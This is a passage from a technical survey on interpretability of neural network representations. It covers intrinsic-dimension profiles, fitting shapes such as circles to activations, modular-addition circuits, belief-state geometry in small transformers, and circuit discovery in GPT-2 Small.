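*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) extended the measurements to transformers that model proteins and images. In three protein models of increasing size, the dimension peaked at about 20, 25 and 32 in the first third of the layers, then settled between 5 and 7 in all three before rising again near the output. Proteins with a distant common ancestor were most reliably close together in the layers after the peak, so researchers can use the dimension's profile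 across layers to find useful ones without labels. During training, the peak formed before the low plateau.

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found a similar peak in dimension in the middle layers of language models. The peak was much lower for random text and absent in untrained models, and the layer where it occurred correlated with the model's quality. Layers roughly from the peak onward did fairly well on tests of grammar and meaning, while earlier layers did poorly.

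These profiles provide little evidence about whether a layer uses features or manifolds. They describe the layer's response to a whole dataset, so a dimension of 20 could come from one curved surface or from many straight features that vary together. They also don't show what any of the 20 coordinates represents.

### What rises when the estimate rises

More recently, *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) disputes that the profiles measure the true intrinsic dimension. Nearly every step in a network is a Lipschitz map, meaning that it never increases the distance between two points by more than some fixed factor. Such a map can bend and stretch a curve, but it cannot spread the curve out to fill a surface. The paper proves that the true intrinsic dimension can therefore never increase from one layer to the next. The estimates increase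 in the early layers of almost every network that researchers have measured, so even the shape of the profile must differ from that of the true dimension.

Under the strict definition of dimension, the set of a language model's activations has dimension zero, because prompts of limited length written with a finite vocabulary can produce only finitely many activations. The activations for weekdays or years are therefore separate points that lie near a curve rather than forming a continuous one.

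To see what the dimension estimates track, Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 prompts from Wikipedia through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B and compared the activations at the last token. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. This pushes their ratios towards 1, which makes TwoNN and related estimators give high dimension estimates. For example, if two neighbours have squared distances of 1 and 4, the ratio of their distances is 2. Adding 20 to both squared distances reduces the ratio to 1.07.

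The number of dimensions in the activations cannot explain the rise, since it was 4,096 in every layer. The average angle between activations barely changed. An entropy that measures how evenly the variance is spread over the principal directions matched the estimates best, rising and falling as they did. If Schulte and Rügamer are right, an estimator designed to ignore flat directions mostly tracks how variance is distributed over them, which is close to what the participation ratio measures.

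An experiment by Ansuini and colleagues supports this reading. They added a random amount of brightness to each image in a set of handwritten digits. This gave the images at most one new way to vary, so it could hardly have lowered their true dimension. But the estimated dimension of the input dropped from about 13 to about 3, because brightness now dominated the distances between images. A network trained on the altered images showed the early rise in dimension, which the same network had not shown on the originals. The rise plausibly occurs because the network removes one dominant but irrelevant direction.

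The critique doesn't undermine the correlation with accuracy, because a number can predict errors even if it is not a dimension. The critique is harder to reconcile with the finding that the count of principal components needed to reach 90 percent of the variance did not distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. That count and an entropy summarize the same variances differently, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but they make it doubtful that spread alone explains the profiles.

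### Testing a named shape

*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2026) introduces supervised multidimensional scaling (SMDS), a method for comparing how well a circle and a line fit the activations. Finding the activations' dimension or plotting them does not show which fits better. SMDS needs a label y for every activation, such as the date in the prompt as a fraction of the year.

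1. Choose a candidate shape by stating how far apart two labels should be. For a circle of radius 1, the distance is 2 sin(πδ), where δ is the shorter way round the year between the two dates. For separate clusters, it is 0 if the labels are equal and 1 if they differ.
2. Find points whose distances match these targets, using the same kind of eigenvector calculation that arranged the seven weekdays in a circle.
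3. Fit a linear map W from the activations to those ideal points.
4. Apply W to activations that played no part in the fit, and compare their distances with the targets.

The error in the last step is the stress,

S = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ²

where the sums run over pairs of inputs and dᵢⱼ is the target distance. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher scores are better. The method can find a circle that principal component analysis misses because other properties of the prompt vary more.

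They compared seven shapes on three small language models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B, and ran further tests on larger Llama models and on versions without instruction tuning. Each prompt described three people and asked a question about time, such as who took a bus first. The table gives the best-fitting shape for six of the tasks. For each of these tasks, the same shape fit best in all three models.

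| Quantity in the prompt | Question | Best-fitting shape |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Who was first? | Circle |
| Date | Who did it in a given season? | Separate clusters |
| Length of an activity | Whose ends first? | Line, logarithmic scale |
| Frequency of a habit | Who does it more often? | Line, logarithmic scale |
| Event of the twentieth century on a person's day of birth | Who is the oldest? | Semicircle |
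| Time of day | Who was last? | Circle |

The best-scoring shape often led by only a small margin. For dates in Llama 3.2 3B, the circle scored 2.27, a circle with evenly spaced steps 2.21, a semicircle 2.15, and separate clusters only 0.46. Tiblias and colleagues repeated the fit on 500 random resamples of the data, and the same shape was reliably ahead. The small lead is therefore stable, but an untested shape might fit even better. When they shuffled the labels, the scores fell sharply, so the method does not find a circle in just any set of points.

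Some of the shapes depend partly on the labels. Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that their durations were logarithmically spaced, which may explain the logarithmic line. When the task was to classify months as warm or cold, six of the seven shapes tied exactly because any of them can fit two groups. The labels in the season task were the four seasons, so the test could not detect any order among days within a season.

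Tiblias and colleagues also claim that models actively use the shapes to reason. The first of their two pieces of evidence is an experiment on the three tasks that Llama 3.2 3B answered best, in which they added noise to the first-layer activation at the last token of the date or time. Noise confined to the subspace that SMDS had found lowered the accuracy, even when the subspace had only two dimensions. The same kind of noise in a random subspace of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the model's answers depend on information in the subspace but, like swapping days in the weekday plane, it doesn't show that the arrangement within the subspace matters. A random subspace is also a weak baseline, because a few dimensions picked at random from thousands contain little information about anything.

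The second ground is a correlation of 0.51 between a model's accuracy on a task and how well the best shape fitted. It appeared only in the three instruction-tuned Llama models, which were the only ones to beat guessing. The correlation was about zero across the three small models of the main study. Dates fitted a circle better in Qwen2.5 3B than in Llama 3.2 3B, with scores of 2.86 and 2.27, although Qwen's answers were no better than chance. GPT-2, which arranges weekdays in a circle but answers questions about them at random, seems to be an ordinary case. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that most models organise the knowledge but some struggle to use it, which weakens their general claim that the shapes support reasoning.

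### Paths through a sentence

The measurements so far treat activations as a cloud and ignore the order in which a network produces them. Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large Language Models Implicitly Learn to Straighten Neural Sentence Trajectories to Construct a Predictive Representation of Natural Language*, studied the order. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the activations at three successive words, the path takes the steps

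v₁ = x₂ − x₁ and v₂ = x₃ − x₂

and the angle between v₁ and v₂ measures how sharply it turns. Averaging the angle over a sentence gives the curvature of its path at that layer.

If the path of activations were straight, a network could predict the next activation by repeating the last step. Hosseini and Fedorenko found that curvature falls from the first layers to the middle layers in trained models but not in untrained ones. Models that predict text better straighten the paths more. Sentences with straighter paths in the middle layers also tend to contain words that are easier for the model to predict.

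"Straighter" is relative here. A path through three unrelated points in a high-dimensional space turns by about 120 degrees on average, because x₂ is added in the first step (x₂ − x₁) and subtracted in the second (x₃ − x₂), so the steps partly point in opposite directions. A path can become much straighter than that and still zigzag. The correlation also doesn't show that later layers make predictions by extending the path in a straight line. Sentences made of common phrases might have both straighter paths and more predictable words for some other reason.

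Step-by-step reasoning produces longer paths because the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports that these paths lie on manifolds with an intrinsic dimension of about 20 to 25, whatever the subject and model size, although the total number of dimensions they occupy varies greatly. However, nearest-neighbour estimates begin to fall below the true value in this range, so manifolds of different dimensions could give similar estimates. Knowing the dimension also doesn't tell us where a path leads. For small networks trained on known processes, researchers can use theory to predict which beliefs the path should pass through, but nobody has such a reference for ordinary reasoning in text.

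Token order does not affect the training objective of a standard sparse autoencoder, one of the discrete methods, because the autoencoder reconstructs each activation separately. Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Priors in Time* that this amounts to assuming that the concepts in a text are independent over time. They found that language model activations violate this assumption, because successive activations are strongly correlated and occupy more dimensions as the text goes on.

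Temporal feature analysis splits each activation into a part that can be predicted from the preceding activations and a remainder that is new. The predictable part tracks information that changes slowly, such as which event a story is describing, and can be used to locate the boundaries between events, which standard sparse autoencoders did less well. This result is evidence against the discrete methods, but it equally supports extending them to account for time, because a sparse list of features can still describe the remainder.

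### How the pictures mislead

Plots of activations often show one average point per value, such as the mean activation for each weekday. Averaging removes noise, but it can also hide how large the noise is. Suppose the seven true averages lie on a circle of radius 1, and individual activations scatter around them with a standard deviation of 0.2 along each of 768 axes. A typical activation is about 5.5 away from its average, more than five times the radius of the circle. An average over 1,000 inputs is only about 0.18 from the true average, so the plot shows seven points close to the circle and none of the scatter.

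Averaging can also make discrete states look like a continuous path. Suppose a network represents the time of day with only two states, morning and evening, and when it switches between them depends on the rest of the text. If the evening state becomes steadily more common from six in the morning to six at night, the hourly averages move steadily along a line from one state to the other, even though no individual activation lies between them. Plotting the individual activations would show only the two states.

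Principal component analysis has a well-known artefact of its own, the horseshoe. If neighbouring items in a sequence are similar and distant ones are not, the main axes are slow waves, for the same reason that they are waves in the statistics of months. With two open ends, the first two coordinates at position t, which runs from 0 to 1, are proportional to

cos(πt) and cos(2πt)

Since cos(2πt) = 2cos²(πt) − 1, the points lie on a parabola, and the plot shows a smooth U. Adding the third axis, cos(3πt), makes the U twist.

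Even a random walk produces a clean curve when plotted on its first two principal axes. If each step goes in a fresh random direction, in a space with far more dimensions than the walk has steps, the variances along the principal axes fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The first axis therefore holds about 61 percent of the variance, and the first two together hold about 76 percent. The curve seems to explain most of the data, although the walk's only structure is that each point is near the one before.

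The U-shaped curves that researchers have found for the years of the twentieth century, and the semicircle that fit best in the SMDS comparison for historical events, are good evidence that a model places the years in order and gives nearby years similar activations. The bend adds little to this evidence, because almost any smooth ordering would produce one.

Some structure is present before any training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this for discrete features in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe each dictionary feature, then scored the descriptions by how well they picked out the tokens that activated the feature. The scores for trained and random networks were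 often similar, especially in the larger models. The scores fell to near chance only when each token received a new random vector every time it appeared.

A random network still gives the same token the same starting vector, and its layers pass on much of that pattern. Heap and colleagues found that dictionary features from random networks tended to respond to a single token or a few, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The usual scores missed this effect of training. Geometric findings also need to be checked against untrained networks. Two of them, the rise and fall of estimated dimension and the straightening of sentence paths, disappear in untrained networks, so the architecture alone can't explain them.

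### Which tests observation can pass

Observation can pass the reading test, and the result is convincing when the controls include shuffled labels, new inputs and untrained networks. It cannot pass the steering or weights tests. The noise experiment by Tiblias and colleagues goes a step beyond observation, but it tests a subspace rather than a shape.

The economy test is a partial exception. SMDS fairly compares a circle and a set of clusters as descriptions of the activations, by testing how well each predicts distances between new activations. The economy test also concerns the network's behaviour, where the evidence is a correlation that held in three models but not in others. Goodfire calls the evidence for curved geometry in neural networks "abundant and undeniable", which is reasonable as a claim about what researchers can read from activations.

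## Small networks trained on known tasks

The weights test is far easier to apply to a network with a single layer than to a language model. Researchers who train a small network choose its task, so they know exactly what the network has to compute and can often check its answer to every possible input. They can also examine every weight. If such a network arranges its activations in a circle, they can usually find out whether later weights use the circle.

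Most of this work concerns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 5 equals 1, because 8 is one more than 7. Finding the day that comes two days after Monday is the same kind of problem.

### Adding numbers as angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs but took around 10,000 passes through them to learn to answer the others, a delayed improvement called grokking. Nanda and colleagues then worked out the network's algorithm from its trained weights.

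The network represents each number n as an angle nθ, where θ = 2πk/113. The frequency k is the whole number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. The network adds a and b in three steps.

1. The embedding, which assigns each input token its starting vector, supplies cos(aθ), sin(aθ), cos(bθ) and sin(bθ).
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply and add these to get the position of the summed angle:

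   cos((a + b)θ) = cos(aθ)cos(bθ) − sin(aθ)sin(bθ)

   sin((a + b)θ) = sin(aθ)cos(bθ) + cos(aθ)sin(bθ)

3. The output weights give each possible answer c a score:

   cos((a + b)θ)cos(cθ) + sin((a + b)θ)sin(cθ) = cos((a + b − c)θ)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of 113.

For 3 + 5 modulo 7, take k = 1, so that θ = 2π/7, or about 51 degrees. The coordinates of 3 are (−0.90, 0.43) and those of 5 are (−0.22, −0.97). The identities in step 2 turn them into (0.62, 0.78), which is the position of the angle 8·2π/7, and also of 1·2π/7, because a full turn changes nothing. The score for each answer is cos(2π(8 − c)/7):

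| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

With one wave modulo 7, the right answer's score is 0.38 higher than the next best. With 113 numbers, that lead would shrink to about 0.0015, so one frequency is not enough. The network of Nanda and colleagues uses five, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up their scores. The five waves peak together only at the right answer. Adding a second wave with k = 2 helps even modulo 7, where it increases the lead from 0.38 to 1.60.

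The evidence for this algorithm comes largely from the weights. A matrix connects the 512 neurons of the MLP to the 113 possible answers, and Nanda and colleagues approximated it with a cosine and a sine wave at each of the five frequencies, with an error of less than 0.55 percent. These ten waves correspond to ten directions in the MLP's activations. Keeping only those directions halved the network's prediction error, while removing them made the network do worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. Replacing the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five cosine formulas cut the error to a fifth of its original value. The geometric description therefore passes the weights test and does well on the economy test, since it replaces a table of 12,769 answers with five frequencies and some trigonometry.

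The embedding also contains a sixth circle, a sizeable component at another frequency, but the later layers make no significant use of it. Someone who looked only at the embedding would have no reason to treat this circle differently from the other five.

One can equally describe the network as a set of discrete parts. Of the 512 neurons, 433 respond mainly to a single frequency. These neurons fall into five groups, one for each frequency, and the output weights from each group carry only that group's frequency. The groups work in parallel, and each operates on a circle.

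Knowing the mechanism also let Nanda and colleagues detect that the circuit had formed before the network's behaviour changed. They tracked how well the network would do if its scores contained only the five frequencies. This measure began to improve between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the network's actual error on new pairs stayed flat.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that networks can use the same circles in two different ways. They trained transformers to add modulo 59. In a standard transformer, whose attention can multiply the two inputs together, they found the algorithm described above, which they called the Clock. They found a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza, in a network with constant attention, which always draws equally on both inputs and so can only add them.

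The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle:

cos((a − b)θ/2) × (cos((a + b)θ/2), sin((a + b)θ/2))

The midpoint lies somewhere inside the circle, at half the angle of the sum or directly opposite. The MLP then doubles its angle. Doubling gives the angle of the sum in either case, since two half turns make a full one. The score for an answer c is

|cos((a − b)θ/2)| × cos((a + b − c)θ)

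In the modulo 7 example, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies 0.62 from the centre at an angle of 4θ. Doubling the angle gives 8θ, as before, but the right answer scores 0.62 instead of 1. For 2 + 5, the right answer scores only 0.22, because 2 and 5 are almost on opposite sides of the circle and their midpoint is close to the centre.

Zhong and colleagues checked that the MLP doubles the angle by listing its outputs for every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) examines the layer's neurons and describes their computation as numerical integration. Suppose the midpoint is at distance r and angle u, and each neuron has a preferred angle φ and computes ReLU(r cos(u − φ)). If each neuron's output weights are proportional to cos 2φ and sin 2φ, then the sum over many neurons with evenly spread preferred angles is proportional to r cos 2u and r sin 2u. The layer can therefore double the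 angle even though it cannot multiply its inputs.

The Clock and Pizza algorithms predict different patterns of scores, and Zhong and colleagues found this difference between their networks. After they reduced the constant-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75 percent. They also slightly changed the embeddings of the two inputs and compared the effects on the scores. If a network begins by averaging its inputs, the effects should be the same. The similarity between the effects was 99 percent in the network with constant attention and 33 percent in the standard one.

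The Pizza network had unused circles too. Each of its three main circles came with an extra one, on which pairs of numbers nearly opposite each other on the main circle sat close together. This should help with the pairs the algorithm handles worst. But accuracy was only 16.7 percent with the extra circles alone, compared with 99.7 percent with the main ones. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the extra circles helped early in training and then fell out of use.

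### A shared shape

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, a paper for ICLR 2026, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the two architectures learn different algorithms. They grouped neurons by frequency and recorded the input to each neuron's ReLU for every pair (a, b). For each group, every pair becomes a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and one can study the shape these points form.

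Their argument rests on an earlier finding that most first-layer neurons receive an input close to

cos(aθ + φ) + cos(bθ + ψ)

where φ and ψ are shifts that differ from neuron to neuron. If φ and ψ are equal within each neuron, the whole group depends on only two numbers, cos(aθ) + cos(bθ) and sin(aθ) + sin(bθ). These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza midpoint, and they fill a disc. If the two shifts are unrelated, the group depends on four numbers, the sine and cosine of each angle, and the points lie on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The Clock's circle requires products of sines and cosines, so neurons of this form cannot produce it.

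They tested this on the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the Clock and the Pizza. In both, two principal components captured more than 99 percent of the variance, and the points formed a disc. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. A torus appeared only in an architecture that passes the two embeddings to the MLP side by side instead of combining them first.

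Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also compared shapes by their Betti numbers, which count separate pieces, loops and enclosed cavities. A disc has the numbers (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). Networks with learned and constant attention had nearly identical distributions of Betti numbers at each depth. This similarity is much weaker evidence than the explicit formula for the disc, because a straight line or a single point also has the numbers (1, 0, 0).

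The reply makes a good case that the published "Clock" network does not compute the Clock's circle before its MLP, but some differences between the architectures remain. On the nudging measure, the statistical distance between the networks with learned and constant attention was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for the input pairs that activate their neurons most strongly. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that neither of Zhong's measures separates the two architectures in every case, but two distributions can differ even when they overlap. They also find that learned attention acts as a weak nonlinearity, which gives a few neurons the kind of product term that the Clock needs.

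*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds a more abstract pattern that the Pizza and Clock networks share. In the published Pizza network, neurons with frequency 15 respond to roughly every fourth number, since the modulus, 59, divided by 15 is about 3.9. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and the sets for different frequencies overlap at the right one. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders after division by several others.

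### When two mechanisms are the same

The networks with learned and constant attention share a mechanism if judged by geometry, because both build a disc, but they may have different mechanisms if judged by wiring, because only one of them can multiply its inputs in the attention layer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a criterion that draws on both geometry and wiring. Under this criterion, two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

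The method creates variants of two networks by changing parts outside each network's circuit. It then tests whether a variant's activations are more similar to those of its original than to those of the other network. Two sets of activations are similar if a linear map can predict each from the other. The score is 1 if the comparison cannot distinguish the networks and 0 if it always can.

Sun and Toneva tried this on transformers they had programmed by hand to check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of their six algorithms sorted the numbers and two counted them. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. They also tested language models on working out who receives an object in a sentence. Other researchers had found that the GPT-2 and Pythia families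 solve this task with different circuits. The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between them.

For ideal versions of the shapes in modular addition, the Clock and the Pizza would count as completely different at that layer under Sun and Toneva's linear measure of similarity. Over all pairs of numbers, the Clock's coordinates have zero correlation with the Pizza's, so no linear map can predict any of the variance in one from the other, even though a point on the disc fully determines the sum. The disc and the torus would also count as different, because a linear map turns the torus into the disc but recovers only half of the variance in the other direction. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also judge similarity by geometry, but they place the disc and the torus in one family because the disc is a projection of the torus. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that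 a linear measure may describe complicated manifolds badly.

They also tie every interpretation to a chosen level of abstraction, which seems right for this dispute. At a coarse level, both kinds of network run the same algorithm, placing numbers on circles and finding the angle of their sum. At a finer level, they may differ in which layer supplies the nonlinearity and in how much the score depends on the gap between a and b. The finer level matters for predicting errors, because a network that relies on midpoints is least reliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. Two networks can have the same shape in one layer and still differ at this level, because their weights may use that shape differently.

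### Beliefs as points in a triangle

Modular addition has a circle built into it, so a harder test of the geometric approach is to predict a less obvious shape before examining the network. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using transformers trained on hidden Markov processes. A hidden Markov process moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens can predict them best by using Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hidden state after every token.

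With three hidden states, the observer's belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1. It corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about each state. Suppose that at each step the machine stays in its current state with probability 0.7 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. The state it ends up in then emits its own token with probability 0.6 and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.2. An observer who starts out considering all three states equally likely and then sees the token A believes (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). Because the machine may move before emitting the next token, the belief then shifts towards the centre of the triangle, to (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). If the next token is also A, the observer multiplies these numbers by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives about (0.73, 0.13, 0.13).

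Each token maps the whole triangle into a smaller region near one corner. Each further token shrinks that region again, so the possible beliefs form a fractal, with smaller patterns inside larger ones.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a three-state process of this kind and used linear regression to look for the beliefs in its 64-dimensional residual stream. They found a plane in which the activations reproduced the predicted fractal. A regression fitted to 20 percent of the inputs still produced the pattern on the other 80 percent, but shuffling the beliefs among the inputs collapsed it to a point at the centre. The match is better evidence than a curve found by inspection, because the theory had fixed the position of every point in advance.

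When trained on a second process, the network kept more information than it takes to predict the next token. Several of the process's 36 possible beliefs give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. The activations of all layers together still distinguished these beliefs. Distances between activations closely matched distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95), and matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (0.31). The final layer alone did not contain the full geometry, presumably because only the next-token prediction matters at that point.

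### How attention builds the beliefs

An ideal observer updates its belief one token at a time, but a transformer's attention processes all earlier tokens in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) traced how a one-layer transformer updates beliefs under this constraint. The OV weights turn each token into a vector pointing towards one corner of the triangle. The QK weights make attention fall off exponentially with distance, almost regardless of what the tokens are. Attention then adds up the weighted vectors, so each earlier token makes a separate correction to the belief.

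In the three-state example above, a correction is multiplied by 0.55 at each step. After two As, the sum gives the first state a probability of 0.75, close to the correct 0.73. But separate corrections cannot adjust for what earlier tokens have already established. After a long run of As, the sum approaches 0.93, while the correct belief levels off at 0.82.

Piotrowski and colleagues accordingly found two fractals. The first, after the attention layer, had the shape expected from a sum of separate corrections. The correct belief geometry appeared only after the MLP. Their theory also predicted the attention pattern and the OV vectors, so it explains both the shape and the weights that build it.

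The result does not clearly favour manifolds over features. A belief is a sum of three directions, one for each hidden state, each weighted by that state's probability. This fits the linear representation hypothesis well but not the assumption of sparsity, because all three directions are active most of the time.

### Several beliefs at once

A network trained on a process with several independent parts could track the probability of every combination of their states or keep a separate belief about each part. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on five independent three-state processes. Each token encoded the outputs of all five, and nothing in the data marked them as separate. Tracking every combination takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs take 5 × 2 = 10.

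The trained network needed 11 dimensions to account for 95 percent of the variance in its activations. By the same measure, it would need 10 to represent the beliefs separately and 135 to represent their combinations. The five beliefs lay in nearly orthogonal planes. Larger networks with room for all the combinations still learned separate beliefs. When the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones, so that representing the beliefs separately lost information, the networks still learned separate beliefs first. At high noise levels, they later used more dimensions to improve their predictions. Overall, the networks used a few separate subspaces with a continuous geometry inside each, much as the revised superposition hypothesis of Engels and colleagues describes.

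These results come from reading the activations. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) also tested whether changing the activations would steer the network's predictions. They trained transformers on pairs of processes that respond to each other's outputs and again found a separate belief about each process. When they replaced the belief about one process with the belief that a different sequence would have produced, the network's predictions moved about 98 percent of the way towards what the new belief implied. Mixtures of the old and new beliefs gave intermediate predictions, as expected if the network uses positions in the triangle rather than a list of memorised cases. The method did not work for every process they tried, so a network may sometimes hold readable beliefs that researchers cannot steer this way.

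### Storing a sequence by size

All the shapes so far are linear in at least one of the senses described in the opening section. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) describe an exception in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained recurrent networks to repeat a sequence after reading it one token at a time into a single running state. The smallest networks recorded each token's position using the size of the token's vector instead of the vector's direction.

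A simplified version of such a code for three tokens would be

h = v₁ + 0.1v₂ + 0.01v₃

where each v is the vector for the token at that position, and the same token has the same vector everywhere. Decimal notation works similarly: in 0.352, the digit 5 means five hundredths because of where it stands. To read the second token, the network has to identify the first, subtract it and look at what remains, like peeling an onion. No direction in the activation stands for "the second token is B".

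In this code, making a token's vector ten times longer moves the token one place earlier in the sequence. This violates the arithmetic sense of linearity that Olah defends, in which a longer vector means a more intense feature. Linear probes and standard sparse autoencoders are not designed to detect such a code. Csordás and colleagues confirmed it by learning a scaling factor for each position and using the factors to change individual tokens.

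The larger networks used linear representations. The onion code is therefore a counterexample to the claim that networks always store information as directions, but it provides little evidence about how often large models store it in other ways. The code uses few dimensions but requires precision, because each additional token must remain readable at a smaller scale.

### One task and plenty of room

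Nanda and colleagues note that their network solves its task with a single circuit, while larger models use many. The network's five circles take up ten of its 128 dimensions. The belief triangle takes up two of 64, and the five separate beliefs take up about ten of 120. Unlike language models, none of these networks has to store more features than it has dimensions, so they lack the main theoretical reason for superposition. This matters for the choice between features and manifolds, because a shape that appears in a network with spare dimensions may not survive when dimensions are scarce. Prieto and colleagues' toy networks arranged the same features differently when they had fewer dimensions.

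The tasks are also unusually clean. Modular addition has rotational symmetry, which makes a circle a natural solution, but the ordinary addition that language models perform lacks this symmetry. Shai and colleagues expect large models to be under even more pressure to keep separate beliefs, because the number of combinations grows quickly. That is plausible, but the parts of real text are seldom independent, and in the experiments with noisy tokens, dependence between parts eventually pushed the networks away from separate beliefs.

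## Ablation, tracing and audits: the evidence for discrete parts

Researchers who train a network to add numbers modulo 113 can guess what a good algorithm would look like before they examine the weights. Nobody can do this for a language model that completes ordinary text, so researchers usually start from the model's parts. They remove or replace one part at a time, keep the parts that affect the behaviour, and try to work out what each of them does. The parts they keep form a circuit. This method provides the best evidence for the discrete view because it intervenes on the model from the start, and because researchers have used it to explain some behaviours of real language models without having to find a geometric shape in the model's representations.

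### The indirect-object circuit

The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the indirect object, and GPT-2 Small almost always gives it a higher probability than "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how the model does this. It measured the behaviour by the logit difference, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of "Mary" divided by that of "John". The logit difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times more probable.

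Path patching was introduced to find which parts of a model are responsible for a behavior. Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output with its output on another prompt, which affects everything downstream. Path patching changes only what one head sends directly to one receiver.

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a corrupted prompt with three unrelated names, which has no right answer. Save the output of every head.
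2. Run the original prompt again, holding every head at its original output except the sender, which gets its output from the corrupted prompt. Record what now arrives at the receiver.
3. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the input recorded in step 2, and let everything after it respond. The change in the logit difference shows how much that one connection matters.

Wang and colleagues began with the model's final output as the receiver and found the heads that affect it directly. They then made those heads the receivers and worked backwards. This identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they grouped into seven classes.

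| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that copy to detect the repeat by a second route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the last token and turn attention away from "John" |
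| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Push the prediction the other way |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers fail |

Apart from the negative heads, the circuit finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining name.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside it with its average output on corrupted prompts, leaving the MLP layers intact. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87 percent of it, a measure of its faithfulness. The name movers' weights also give the circuit some support. When Wang and colleagues passed the vector for a name through a name mover's OV weights, that name came out near the top of the predictions more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an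 average head.

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only about 5 percent, because backup heads took over the copying. Someone who looked only at that result could easily have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. Ablation measures what a model can do without a part, which may differ from what the part does when it is present.

A circuit also reveals little about the form in which its parts pass information to each other. The S-inhibition heads pass on both the position and the identity of the repeated name, and GPT-2's position vectors lie on a helix. The circuit diagram would look the same whether the heads sent the position as a point on a curve or as one of many separate directions. There is good evidence that GPT-2 Small uses these heads, but it doesn't show what form the information passed between them takes.

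### What a faithfulness score measures

Path patching by hand is slow, and Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated much of it in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC, treats the model as a graph whose edges are the connections between heads and MLP layers. It works backwards from the output, replacing the value at each edge with the value from a corrupted prompt. If the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the edge. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32, it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small. Earlier manual work had already identified all 68.

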